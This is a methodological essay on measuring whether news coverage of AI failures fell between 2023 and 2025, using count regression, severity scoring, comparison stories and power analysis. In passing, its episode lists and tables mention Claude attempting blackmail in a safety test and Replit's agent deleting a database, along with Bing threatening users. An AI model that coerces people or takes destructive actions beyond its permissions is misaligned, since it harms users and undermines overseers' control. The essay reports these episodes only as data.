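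An increase of one standard deviation in search interest, about 24 points on the 100-point scale, was associated with 1.88 times as many incidents. The estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.121), and the published standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 4.2, which is compatible with anything from a slight decrease to a fourfold increase. The linear time trend was not significant either. Tools, searches and incidents all grew over the same years, which makes the separate effects hard to estimate.

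The choice of offset also affected what the researchers could conclude about 2025. From February to September there were 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series, but the adjusted risk was close to its long-term average because the exposure index had grown so much. The researchers leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal or whether this was just "the denominator outpacing the numerator". They had also rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so its highest value is ten times its lowest regardless of how much the number of stars changed, and the offset treats that as a tenfold difference in exposure.

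A test of habituation can use this design but not its control for search interest, because attention is now the outcome. Suppose people lost interest in chatbot failures between 2023 and 2025, so that both searches and articles about each failure fell by half. In a regression of articles on year, a control for searches could account for the whole decline, leaving no effect of year even though habituation had occurred.

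### Measuring how fast coverage fades

Dividing by the amount of AI news can't correct for faster news cycles, because a story can reach the same peak as before and then disappear sooner. The usual measure of how quickly coverage fades is its half-life, the time daily coverage takes to fall by half. If a story draws 80 articles on its peak day, 40 the next day and 20 the day after that, its half-life is one day.

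Real coverage is less regular, so analysts usually fit a curve to the days after the peak. If coverage declines at a constant rate *λ*, the number of articles *t* days after the peak is

*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × e^(−*λt*),

and the half-life is ln 2 ÷ *λ*, or about 0.69 ÷ *λ*. The analyst can estimate *λ* from the slope of a line through the logarithms of the daily counts.

A shorter half-life lowers an episode's total coverage even if the peak stays the same. With 80 articles on the peak day and a half-life of two days, an episode gets about 249 articles in seven days. With a half-life of one day, it gets about 159, or 36% fewer. If coverage of floods and elections also began to fade twice as fast, the decline would be due to a faster news cycle rather than anything specific to AI.

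Weekends can distort estimates of how quickly coverage fades because many newspapers publish less then. The New York Times column about Bing appeared on a Thursday, two days before the weekend, while Grok's antisemitic posts peaked on a Tuesday, which left three more weekdays. Bing's coverage could therefore seem to fade faster just because the weekend came sooner. Dividing each day's count by everything the outlets published that day largely corrects for this, and is one of the best uses of all news as a denominator.

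Passing mentions distort the half-life in the other direction. Suppose articles mainly about an episode number 80, 40, 20, 10 and 5 on its first five days, and another 10 articles mention it in passing each day. The combined counts fall from 90 to 15, so the half-life comes out at about one and a half days instead of one. Passing mentions probably became more common by 2025, so including them could hide a real speed-up. Second waves, such as a company's apology a week later, also need to be treated separately, because a single curve can't describe two peaks. The OECD's monitor is of little use here, since it stops adding articles after four days.

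The best-known evidence that collective attention has become shorter predates the AI episodes. In Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues' data, the time that hashtags stayed among the 50 most used on Twitter fell by about a third between 2013 and 2016, or about 12% a year. If coverage of AI episodes had shortened at the same rate, it would have been 23% shorter in 2025 than in 2023, even without any habituation to AI.

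There is no strong reason to assume that news coverage sped up as much as the turnover of Twitter hashtags did. A hashtag can drop out of the top 50 because others overtake it, even if people use it as often as before, and newspaper editors don't choose stories the way Twitter users choose hashtags. Twitter also changed a great deal after 2016. The hashtag figures make a general speed-up plausible, but researchers have to measure its size between 2023 and 2025 in the same outlets that covered the AI episodes.

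### Comparison stories

The most direct way to measure a general speed-up in the news cycle is to track the same outlets' coverage of other kinds of bad news. Data breaches and car recalls are good candidates because they happen often and have clear start dates and a simple measure of size, such as the number of customers or vehicles affected. Regulators also publish lists of recalls, so an analyst can include those that no newspaper covered.

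Suppose articles per AI episode fell from 100 in 2023 to 70 in 2025, and articles per data breach of similar size fell from 50 to 40. AI coverage is at 70% of its earlier level and breach coverage at 80%. Dividing one by the other gives

0.70 ÷ 0.80 = 0.875.

If AI episodes had otherwise followed the same trend as breaches, only a 12.5% decline would be specific to AI. The same calculation works for half-lives. If the half-life fell from 2 days to 1.5 for AI episodes and from 4 days to 3 for breaches, both fell by a quarter, so there is no sign that interest in AI failures faded unusually fast.

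The comparison depends on choosing stories whose coverage AI did not affect. Many technology reporters cover both data breaches and AI. If editors moved them to AI after 2023, coverage of breaches would fall as a result, and subtracting that decline would hide part of any habituation to AI. Readers may also have grown tired of breaches, which were familiar long before ChatGPT. Car recalls avoid the staffing problem, since different reporters usually cover them, but a recall of faulty driver-assistance software is partly an AI story. The analyst should exclude such recalls, along with breaches at AI companies. In November 2026, for example, the OECD's monitor listed a breach that exposed data from more than 100 Korean corporate accounts with Anthropic's Claude.

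Using several comparisons makes these problems easier to spot.

| Comparison story | What a similar decline would suggest |
|---|---|
| Data breaches | Less interest in technology failures generally, or fewer reporters covering them |
| Car recalls | Less coverage of product failures of any kind |
| Floods of similar severity | A faster news cycle or smaller newsrooms |
| Launches of AI models | Less interest in AI as a whole |

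Coverage of model launches is an especially useful comparison because it helps distinguish a loss of interest in AI from a loss of interest in its failures. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4 was a main topic of generative AI news in March 2023, as were GPT-4o in May 2024 and Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025. If articles per major launch fell as much as articles per failure, editors may have begun to see AI as ordinary. Habituation to failures becomes more likely if only articles per failure fell, provided the launches and failures were comparable in importance across the years.

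Coverage of the comparison stories may follow different trends. If coverage of breaches fell by 20%, coverage of recalls stayed level and coverage of floods rose by 10%, the average would be a decline of about 3%, but that figure would depend on which stories the analyst picked. It is better to choose the comparison stories before counting and to report the AI result against each one. If coverage of AI failures fell by more than coverage of every comparison story, a faster news cycle is unlikely to be the main reason.

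## Adjusting for severity and other differences between episodes

An analyst who has allowed for the growth of AI news and for faster news cycles still has to compare events that differ in severity. If newspapers write more about a user's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot than about a chatbot that insults a user, the difference shows nothing about habituation. The analyst therefore has to give each episode a severity score and compare episodes with similar scores.

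The mix of recorded failures changed during the period. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the number of moderate- or high-severity incidents in several categories of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, although some of that rise may only reflect a larger database. The repository also found that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen each year since 2021, while the share that people caused intentionally has grown.

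### Scales for severity

Until November 2024, the OECD's incident monitor sorted incidents into four levels: death, serious but non-fatal injury, non-physical harm (including very minor injuries), and hazard, meaning harm that had not happened. This scale distinguishes a fatal crash from a rude chatbot reply, but barely distinguishes the famous chatbot failures from each other. Gemini's images, Grok's antisemitic posts and Replit's deleted database would all count as non-physical harm, and Claude's blackmail test would be a hazard.

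*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides harm into tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, and intangible harm, such as discrimination or distress. It also distinguishes harm that happened from harm that could have happened. If a self-driving car misses a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way, it is a near-miss, and if the junction is empty, it is a harm issue.

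The CSET framework has no levels of severity, which Hoffmann and Frase left to a future version. They also report that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish soccer club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, which some people might call an inconvenience and others emotional distress. When CSET applied the framework to the AI Incident Database, it did not separate actual from potential intangible harm because the distinction was too unclear. Most chatbot failures fall under intangible harm.

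The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page describes an earlier CSET scale with five levels, from negligible to critical. But each level above negligible includes harm that "nearly" happened, so a death and a narrow escape can get the same score. A separate field records whether harm occurred, but annotators marked it as unclear for 44 of 100 incidents. By 2024, only 214 incidents had labels from CSET's later taxonomy, according to Paeth and colleagues, so most episodes would need new ratings anyway.

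The MIT tracker has the most detailed severity scores. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, it now rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes data from June 2026, when the tracker had ten categories and scored direct, indirect and inferred harm separately in each, for 1,498 incidents. Those data had no category for psychological harm, so they are a poor basis for rating a chatbot that frightened its users.

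| Scale | Levels | Treatment of potential harm | Main weakness here |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, before November 2024 | Four | All of it is one level, "hazard" | Most chatbot failures share a level |
| CSET framework | None | Near-misses and issues are separate from events | No measure of how bad the harm was |
| MIT tracker | Five in each of 13 categories | No separate score | Levels in different categories are not equivalent |

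The tracker's severity levels can't simply be added across categories. Mylius (2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*) explains that they measure relative severity only within a category. A 3 for privacy plus a 1 for property damage is not the same amount of harm as a 4 for physical injury. An analyst can compare episodes within one category, or write a single scale for all categories with examples for each level.

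### Harm done and harm that could have followed

Many cases of AI misbehavior did little harm but suggested that much worse was possible. A single score either omits one of these facts or blends them, so it is better to give each episode two scores, one for the harm it did and one for the harm it suggested was possible. The ratings below are illustrative, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (death or comparable harm).

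| Episode | Harm done | Harm that could have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bing threatens users | 1 | 1 |
| Claude attempts blackmail in a test | 0 | 3 |
| Replit's agent deletes a database | 2 | 3 |
| A user dies by suicide after a chatbot encourages it | 4 | 4 |

On harm done alone, Claude's blackmail attempt is the mildest of the four. On potential harm, it ranks with the deleted database.

The potential-harm score depends on which system the rater imagines and what access it has. Bing gets a 1 if raters consider what that chatbot could have done with the access it had in February 2023, since it could not carry out its threats. It might get a 3 if they consider what a more capable successor could do. Considering successors gives nearly every episode a high score, which makes the scale useless for comparisons. Raters should therefore consider the same system, with the access its users could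 ordinarily give it.

Potential harm is harder to rate than actual harm, even with a clear rule. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* reports that coders who independently classified 150 of its incidents involving children reached acceptable agreement on the category of harm but only moderate agreement on the worst-case flags. A tracker's labels can also mix actual and potential harm. In late November 2026, the OECD's monitor gave the harm type "Physical (death)" to an entry about the Pentagon's plans for AI in armored vehicles, although nobody had been hurt.

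### When coverage shapes the severity score

Since November 2024, a language model has assigned the severity labels in the OECD's monitor. The monitor gives it three articles about each event, each from a different outlet and selected by the outlet's rank in its country. A widely covered failure is likely to have three long articles from major newspapers, with interviews and expert warnings, while an obscure one may have only a single short report. The model could therefore rate the widely covered failure as more severe even if both did the same harm.

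If severity labels depend on how much coverage an episode received, adjusting for severity can hide the decline the analyst is trying to measure. Suppose 2023 and 2025 each had ten equally harmful episodes. In 2023, each drew 100 articles. In 2025, two drew 100 and eight drew 40, so the average fell from 100 to 52. If the model labels an episode "serious" only when it has drawn at least 80 articles, all ten episodes from 2023 are serious but only two from 2025 are. An analyst who compares only the serious episodes finds an average of 100 articles in both years and reports no change.

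The bias can also exaggerate a decline. The MIT AI Risk Repository found fewer "negligible" ratings for toxic and malicious content each year over seven years. The content may have become worse, or reporters may have started describing it more harshly. If reporters' descriptions changed, a 2025 episode would get a higher severity score than an identical one from 2023, and the same number of articles would look like a weaker reaction.

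Ordinary labeling errors are also a problem. The OECD's older classifier read only the sentence that mentioned the incident and the next two. Its precision and recall for the level of harm were both 76%. Because the classifier gave each incident exactly one level and the OECD averaged over all incidents, about one label in four was wrong.

For example, suppose that severe episodes draw 200 articles each and mild ones 40 in both years, but severe episodes make up half of the 2023 list and only a fifth of the 2025 list. If 24% of each kind are mislabeled, then 76% of the episodes labeled severe are severe in 2023, but only 44% are in 2025. The average coverage of episodes labeled severe therefore falls by almost a third, from 162 articles to 111, even though coverage of severe and mild episodes has not changed.

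### Rating episodes blind

The best remedy is for people to rate the harm without knowing how much attention it received. One person writes a short, neutral summary of each episode and takes no part in the rating. The summary describes what the system did, to whom, with what access and with what known result. It leaves out the date, the company, the number of articles and the company's response, since an apology is partly a reaction to coverage. For Grok, it could read:

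> A chatbot on a social network posted messages that insulted an ethnic group and praised a dictator responsible for genocide. Anyone on the network could read them. There are no known injuries or financial losses.

The raters then score summaries from both years in random order. Mylius's tracker already does something similar, using one request to a language model to identify the harms in the reports and a second to rate their severity. The second request omits the reports' commentary, which had contributed to mistakes. Spot checks still suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity score one or two points away from a human's.

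Raters may recognize a famous case even without names. The analyst can ask after each rating whether the rater recognized the case, then repeat the analysis without the scores from those who did. A neutral summary can't include facts that nobody uncovered, and episodes that got little coverage will have more of these missing facts. Court filings, company reports and the original screenshots can fill some of the gaps.

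Studies need to report agreement between raters alongside their results, and to measure it before the raters discuss their disagreements. In a pilot study by MIT, two experts rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was only 0.31 on weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Several language models agreed with the experts' consensus ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard.

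Averaging several raters helps. If one rater's scores have reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

*kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

Treating 0.31 as *r*, five raters would reach 1.55 ÷ 2.24 = 0.69. With a few dozen short summaries, five raters are affordable.

### One entry can stand for one person or thousands

Severity scores also have to apply to comparable units, and database entries are not always comparable. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many conversations per year involved an AI system encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm when an American user sought support. They used a language model to find matching entries in the AI Incident Database and estimate how many instances of harm each covered.

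| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Instances of harm in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| Individual cases among the OECD entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

Both entries from 2024 concerned one person's suicide. The 12 from 2025 consisted of six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composite stories about a general problem. Two of the composites accounted for almost all of the increase in the harm count. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

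The last row comes from a separate calculation. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that rate to all major chatbots and multiplied it by the estimated share of bad replies, which fell from about 60% to 8% by late 2025. The estimate generalizes from one company, but it shows that the recorded count is a poor measure of the size of the problem.

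An analyst should mark each entry as a single case, a test or a composite, and compare only entries of the same type. For single cases, the relevant number is how many people that case harmed. OpenAI's statistic may have been important news, but it wasn't an episode and shouldn't be compared with single cases. Dividing articles by recorded harm without separating the types would make attention appear to have fallen by a factor of thousands.

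### What disaster coverage depends on

The economists Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied the same problem in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, using a much larger sample of 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. They recorded whether the evening news on a major American network covered each disaster, from two days before it to 40 days after, and found that about one in ten was covered.

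Their paper opens by comparing two storms in India. In May 1999, the networks did not cover a storm that killed a reported 278 people on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, they had covered one that killed 250.

Eisensee and Strömberg measured competing news as the number of minutes newscasts gave to their first three items each day, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. They then estimated how the chance of coverage changed with competing news and severity, holding constant the country, disaster type, month and year.

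| Difference between disasters | Change in the chance of coverage |
|---|---|
| Ten times as many deaths | Up 11 to 14 percentage points |
| Ten times as many people affected | Up about 3 points |
| 2.4 more minutes for the first three items | Down 4 points |
| During the Olympic Games | Down 5 points |

The paper rounds the effect of deaths to about ten points, but its published coefficients imply 11 to 14. The effects of competing news are large for events that had only about a one-in-ten chance of coverage to begin with.

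The type of disaster mattered even more. The networks covered 33% of earthquakes and 30% of volcanic disasters, but only 4% of droughts and 3% of food shortages. According to the paper's introduction, a drought must kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic disaster that kills one. But in the paper's results, the figure close to 40,000 (38,920) is for food shortages, and the figure for droughts is 2,395.

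Both ratios are very imprecise. The sample has only 38 food shortages, and changing their estimated effect by one standard error multiplies or divides the ratio by about five. But newer data show the same general pattern. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that foreign coverage rises strongly with deaths but favors earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods and droughts. Two AI episodes are therefore comparable only if they match in the kind of failure as well as in severity.

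### Applying the design to AI episodes

The disaster study's method can be adapted fairly directly. The two severity scores replace deaths and people affected, the kind of failure replaces the type of disaster, and the company replaces the country. Eisensee and Strömberg included the year only to remove long-term trends, but a test of habituation has to estimate the change between years.

To adjust for competing news, an analyst can calculate what share of the outlets' articles went to the three biggest other stories in the week of each episode. The Olympics can't serve as the measure of competing news when comparing 2023 with 2025, because the only Games in that period took place in the summer of 2024.

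Disasters are also easier to study than AI episodes because nobody chooses their date. Eisensee and Strömberg checked that deadlier disasters did not tend to coincide with busier news days. A company can choose to publish a test result on a busy news day, and may be more tempted to do so if the result is bad. The analyst should check whether competing news has a similar effect on coverage of episodes that users discovered, since companies have less control over when those become public.

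An AI episode whose consequences nobody investigated should be marked "unknown" instead of 0. Eisensee and Strömberg lacked figures for deaths or people affected for 44% of the disasters, and they treated recorded zeros as missing. By contrast, the MIT tracker's "negligible" category includes incidents with no reported harm.

Several other differences could affect coverage at any level of severity.

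| Difference | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company fame | Articles about the company in the month before | Microsoft compared with a start-up |
| Identifiable victim | Whether the first source points to a particular person | One teenager compared with a statistic |
| Shareable evidence | Whether a single screenshot shows the failure | Grok's posts compared with a long test report |
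| Political angle | Whether the failure touches a partisan dispute | Gemini's pictures of the founding fathers |
| Competing news | Share of coverage that went to the biggest other stories | A quiet week compared with an election |

Everything in this table should be either fixed before coverage begins or unaffected by it. A victim's name, for example, may be public only because reporters looked for it, so the table takes this information from the first source. Lawsuits, apologies and product withdrawals don't belong in the adjustment because coverage helps cause them.

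### Matching, stratifying and regression

Matching means pairing each 2023 episode with the most similar one from 2025. Bing's threats and Grok's antisemitic posts are a reasonable pair. In both cases, a publicly available chatbot produced hostile messages that were easy to share as screenshots, and there were no known injuries. But Grok's posts were public from the start and had a stronger political angle. Bing's threats also came only days after Microsoft launched the chatbot with great publicity.

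Suppose that Bing drew 500 articles in seven days and Grok drew 400, a decline of 20%. If other episodes show that a political angle raises coverage by 50%, Grok would have drawn 400 ÷ 1.5 = 267 articles without its political angle, and the decline becomes 47%. If the recent launch also raised Bing's coverage by 30%, Bing would otherwise have drawn 500 ÷ 1.3 = 385 articles, and the decline becomes 1 − 267 ÷ 385 = 31%. Comparing one pair is easy to understand and check, but adjusting for each remaining difference would change the result again. The analyst therefore needs many pairs, chosen before anyone counts the articles.

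Stratifying uses more of the data. The analyst sorts the episodes into a few bands of severity and compares the years within each band.

| Invented figures | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe episodes | 4, with 150 articles each | 4, with 120 each | Down 20% |
| Mild episodes | 6, with 50 articles each | 16, with 40 each | Down 20% |
| All episodes | Average of 90 | Average of 56 | Down 38% |
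| All, with the 2023 mix in both years | Average of 90 | Average of 72 | Down 20% |

The last row weights severe episodes at 40% in both years, so the 2025 average is 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 40 = 72. Almost half of the apparent decline came from the additional mild episodes. Stratifying works well for one or two differences, but dividing episodes by severity, political angle and company fame at once would leave most groups empty.

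Regression can handle more differences because it assumes a regular relationship, such as a fixed percentage more coverage for each extra point of severity. That assumption becomes risky if episodes from different years hardly overlap in severity. If every severe episode happened in 2025, any estimate of how much coverage one would have drawn in 2023 depends on the assumed relationship. A few dozen episodes are also too few to estimate many effects. One solution is to estimate the effect of competing news from the same outlets' coverage of hundreds of data breaches, then apply that figure to the AI episodes.

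### Should novelty be held constant?

An analyst may also want to adjust for novelty, since the first chatbot to threaten its users is bigger news than the tenth. The objection is that the loss of novelty is part of habituation, so holding novelty constant would remove the effect the test is meant to find.

Suppose the first episode of a given kind always draws 200 articles and a repeat draws 100. If 2023 had six firsts and four repeats, and 2025 had two firsts and eight repeats, the average fell from 160 articles per episode to 120. An analyst who compares firsts with firsts and repeats with repeats would find no decline, even though coverage per episode fell by 25% because more of the failures were familiar.

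The objection is right that the main estimate should adjust for severity but not for novelty. Editors may ignore a tenth threat because it reveals less than the first, not because they are numb to it, but they are still reacting less to an equally severe event. Their reason matters more for interpreting the decline than for measuring it, because editors who skip repeats may still react strongly to something new.

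A second analysis can test this by comparing only the first episode of each kind of failure. If these drew as much coverage in 2025 as in 2023, the press was discounting repetition. If they also drew less, it was losing interest in AI failures more generally. The answer depends on how broadly the analyst defines a kind. Microsoft's chatbot Tay praised Hitler on Twitter in 2016, so Grok's posts were a repeat if the kind is "a chatbot publishes hateful messages", but a first if it is "a chatbot names itself after Hitler". The written rule for choosing episodes should therefore include these definitions.

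Repetition doesn't always reduce coverage, at least in the short term. Eisensee and Strömberg looked for "disaster fatigue" but found that networks were about 7% more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent within the previous three days. Editors may have been looking for related stories, or the subject may have been unusually prominent that week. Three days is too short to test whether interest fades over two years, but the finding is a reason to record how long ago the last similar AI failure happened as well as how many came before.

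## Estimating a trend from few episodes

Once every episode has an article count and a severity score, an analyst can estimate whether attention per episode fell between 2023 and 2025. This is difficult mainly because each year has few episodes and their coverage varies enormously. A count regression uses the data efficiently and shows how uncertain the estimate is.

### Building the regression

The outcome is the number of articles about an episode within 14 days of its start. Some studies use shorter windows. *Mass Shootings, Community Mobility, and the Relocation of Economic Activity* (2025) counted online articles for one week after each shooting. But in *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, Lugos and Gruppi (2026) found that coverage of 12 deadly American disasters and attacks peaked on average five days after the event and returned to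 its usual level after ten. A one-week window would end soon after that peak. Coverage of AI episodes may fade sooner, in which case the second week would add few articles.

The model is

log(expected articles) = *a* + *b* × date + *c* × severity + *d* × company + *f* × competing news + log(AI news).

Date is the number of years since 1 January 2023, so an episode on 1 July 2025 has a date of 2.5. Severity is the blind rating. Company is the logarithm of the number of articles about the company in the month before. There are too few episodes to estimate a separate coefficient for each company, and if all of xAI's episodes happened in 2025, an effect of xAI would be confounded with an effect of that year. Competing news is the share of coverage that went to the biggest other stories. AI news is an offset, one of three ways to treat it.

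The model predicts a logarithm, so the analyst has to convert *b* into a percentage. If *b* is −0.25, coverage is multiplied by e^(−0.25) = 0.78 each year, a fall of 22%. Over two years the factor is 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.61, a fall of 39%. In *Too many zeros and/or highly skewed?*, Green (2021) interprets a coefficient of −0.106 the same way in a study of YouTube videos about scoliosis, where each extra point for accuracy was associated with about 10% fewer views.

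With the offset, *b* measures the change in coverage relative to the volume of AI news. Suppose an episode drew 100 articles in January 2023 and AI news doubled by January 2025. The estimated decline of 22% a year in relative coverage is a factor of 0.61 over two years, so the model predicts 100 × 2 × 0.61 = 122 articles for a comparable episode in January 2025. A report should give both the 22% annual decline in relative coverage and the 22% rise in the number of articles over two years.

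### Why a Poisson model is too confident

The simplest model for counts is the Poisson model, which assumes that the variance equals the mean. Under this model, if comparable episodes average 100 articles, the standard deviation is 10 and nearly all episodes draw between 80 and 120. News coverage varies far more than that. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) matched 470 disasters and terrorist attacks from the first half of 2020 with articles published within seven days. The median event drew 13 articles in English, the most covered drew 2,405, and some drew none.

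A negative binomial model allows for this extra variation. *Modeling Count Outcomes from HIV Risk Reduction Interventions* gives its variance as

variance = *μ* × (1 + *αμ*),

where *μ* is the mean and *α* measures how much comparable cases differ. When *α* is close to 0, the model becomes a Poisson model. With a mean of 100 and an *α* of 1.44, the variance is 14,500 and the standard deviation is 120.

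The conclusion can depend on the choice of model. Suppose 12 episodes in 2023 averaged 100 articles each and 12 comparable episodes in 2025 averaged 80.

| Model (invented figures) | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | Down 20% | Down 27% to down 13% |
| Negative binomial, *α* = 1.44 | Down 20% | Down 69% to up 110% |

The 2,160 articles cluster around 24 episodes, because one newspaper's story prompts others to follow, but the Poisson model treats the articles as independent. Green's YouTube data have the same problem. A Poisson model and a version that estimates the variance from the data both gave a coefficient of −0.102, but the standard error was 0.001 in the Poisson model and 0.049 in the other version.

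The closest precedent for AI episodes is *Why Do Some Terrorist Attacks Receive More Media Attention Than Others?* (2019). Kearns, Betus and Lemieux counted articles about each of 136 attacks in the United States between 2006 and 2015 and used negative binomial models to compare coverage by perpetrator, target, arrest and number of deaths. Although 36 attacks had no coverage, a test favored the ordinary negative binomial model over one with a separate process for zeros. *International news flows theory revisited through a space-time interaction model* (2018) also chose a negative binomial model after comparing three models of how often news media mention foreign countries.

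A Poisson model is adequate for some counts in this field. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes variances 12 to 14 times the mean in its data, but for driverless-car incidents counted by the month they happened, the variance was only 1.2 times the mean, and a Poisson model fitted about as well as one that allows for extra variance. Those are incidents per month, which cluster much less than articles per incident.

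In *Accurate inference in negative binomial regression*, Kenne Pagui, Salvan and Sartori (2020) warn that the usual estimate of *α* can be substantially biased when there are few observations. If the estimate is too low, the interval for the yearly change will be too narrow. They offer a corrected method. An analyst can also resample whole episodes at random many times to see how much the result varies, as Kearns and colleagues did.

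### How large a decline 24 episodes can reveal

Before counting articles, the analyst should calculate how large a decline the sample could detect. This depends mostly on the residual standard deviation of the log article count, which measures how much coverage differs between episodes after the model accounts for severity and the other predictors. A value of 1.2 means about two thirds of comparable episodes draw between 0.3 and 3.3 times the typical number of articles.

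Nobody appears to have published this figure for AI episodes, so 1.2 is an assumption. The 470 disasters and attacks suggest it is reasonable. They averaged about 40 English articles each, three times the median. If the logarithms of the article counts follow a bell curve, that ratio implies a standard deviation of about 1.5. The predictors would have to explain a third of the variance to bring it down to 1.2. Severity alone may not explain that much. An eruption in the Philippines that killed one person drew 2,617 articles, while an earthquake in Turkey that killed 41 drew 1,100.

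With 12 episodes in each year, the standard error of the difference between the years is

1.2 × √(1/12 + 1/12) = 0.49.

Analysts usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power) with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The change then has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. With a standard error of 0.49, that is 2.8 × 0.49 = 1.37 on the log scale. Since e^(−1.37) = 0.25, coverage would have to fall by about three quarters.

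To detect a halving, which is 0.693 on the log scale, the number of episodes needed per year is

*n* = 2 × 1.2² × 2.8² ÷ 0.693² ≈ 47.

| Episodes per year | Standard error | Smallest decline with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 24 | 0.35 | 62% |
| 47 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 38% |
| 450 | 0.08 | 20% |

If coverage really halved, a study with 12 episodes a year would have only a 29% chance of finding a significant decline, so a result of "no significant change" would be little evidence against a decline. A significant result would exaggerate the halving, because the estimated drop has to be at least 62% to pass the test.

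These figures depend on the assumptions that coverage varies equally in both years, the years have a similar mix of severe and minor episodes, every episode has at least one article, and the episodes are independent. The last assumption is doubtful when one chatbot fails repeatedly. If the 12 episodes came in groups of three, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would be only as informative as six independent ones. Counting errors also add variation. In the study of disasters and attacks, a keyword search did reasonably well on average, but its precision fell to 21% for one event.

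In a model with a steady yearly change, adding 12 episodes from 2024 hardly improves the estimate of the slope, because they fall in the middle of the period. They do help to estimate the effect of severity and to check whether the decline was steady.

Reaching 47 episodes a year requires including smaller cases. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's count of 149 AI incidents for 2023, but that total includes scams and other deliberate misuse. Many of the remaining cases drew only a handful of articles, and a count of two or three articles is a noisy measure of interest.

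### When one episode reverses the result

One very large episode can turn a decline into a rise. In an invented example, each of the 12 episodes from 2023 drew 100 articles. In 2025, 11 episodes drew 60 articles each and one drew 1,200.

| Measure (invented figures) | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 155 | Up 55% |
| Mean without the largest 2025 episode | 100 | 60 | Down 40% |
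| Median | 100 | 60 | Down 40% |
| Average of the logarithms, converted back | 100 | 77 | Down 23% |

A negative binomial model has the same problem because it also compares means. It would estimate a rise of 55%, with a wide interval.

Stories with far more coverage than the rest are normal in news data. In the study by Kearns and colleagues, 17% of terrorist attacks were outliers by the usual statistical definition, and the most covered ones drew more than twice as much coverage as the next. The study kept all the outliers because extreme differences are a real feature of how the press covers terrorism. The same argument applies to AI episodes, since deleting the biggest story would remove the one that most people saw.

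A leave-one-out check shows how much the result depends on any single episode. The analyst refits the model without each episode in turn and reports the highest and lowest estimates. If the estimated yearly change ranges from −25% to −15%, no single episode determines the result, but with a range of −25% to +20%, the report should name the episode responsible.

Comparing medians limits the influence of the largest stories, but the median depends heavily on how many minor episodes the list includes. Quantile regression handles this better because it can hold severity constant while estimating how the median or another percentile, rather than the average, changes with date. If median coverage fell but the 90th percentile did not, editors may have lost interest in ordinary failures while still covering the biggest ones heavily. With 24 episodes, however, the 90th percentile depends on two or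 three cases.

### Why 2023 is a risky baseline

In early 2023, chatbots were new to most people and in the news almost daily, so coverage of AI failures may have been unusually high. If coverage then fell to an ordinary level, the decline would be real but would not show that people had grown used to AI misbehavior.

The offset for AI news removes only part of this effect, because coverage of generative AI in online media peaked in January 2024, while surprise at what a chatbot might say probably peaked in early 2023.

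Chance can produce a high baseline too. *Regression to the mean* (2005) explains that unusually large measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which makes natural variation look like a real change. The effect is stronger when researchers select cases for their extreme starting values. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* notes that the effect occurs in whole groups as well as individuals, and is easy to mistake for the effect of a program when there is no comparison group.

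With the same standard deviation of 1.2 and 12 episodes in a year, chance alone puts a year's typical coverage at least 41% above its long-run level about one year in six. If coverage returns to that level the next year, it will fall by at least 29% (1 ÷ 1.41 = 0.71), even if editors' interest hasn't changed. People probably began to ask whether attention was declining partly because they remembered the huge reaction to Bing, so 2023 is the kind of starting year that regression to the mean affects most.

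A straight-line model can also make a single drop look like a continuing decline. If comparable episodes drew 150 articles in 2023 and 100 in both 2024 and 2025, the model would estimate a fall of 18% a year, even though coverage was flat from 2024 to 2025. The analyst should therefore repeat the estimate without 2023. Adding episodes from before ChatGPT would also help, although few people could use a capable chatbot then. Coverage of AI model launches is another useful comparison, because the excitement of 2023 increased that coverage too.

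### Separating the calendar from repetition

The date coefficient shows whether coverage fell over time, but habituation depends on repetition. To test it more directly, an analyst can replace date with the number of earlier similar episodes:

log(expected articles) = *a* + *r* × earlier similar episodes + the same other terms.

If *r* is −0.36, each repeat draws 30% less coverage than the one before. The table compares this with a 30% annual decline that affects every kind of failure equally.

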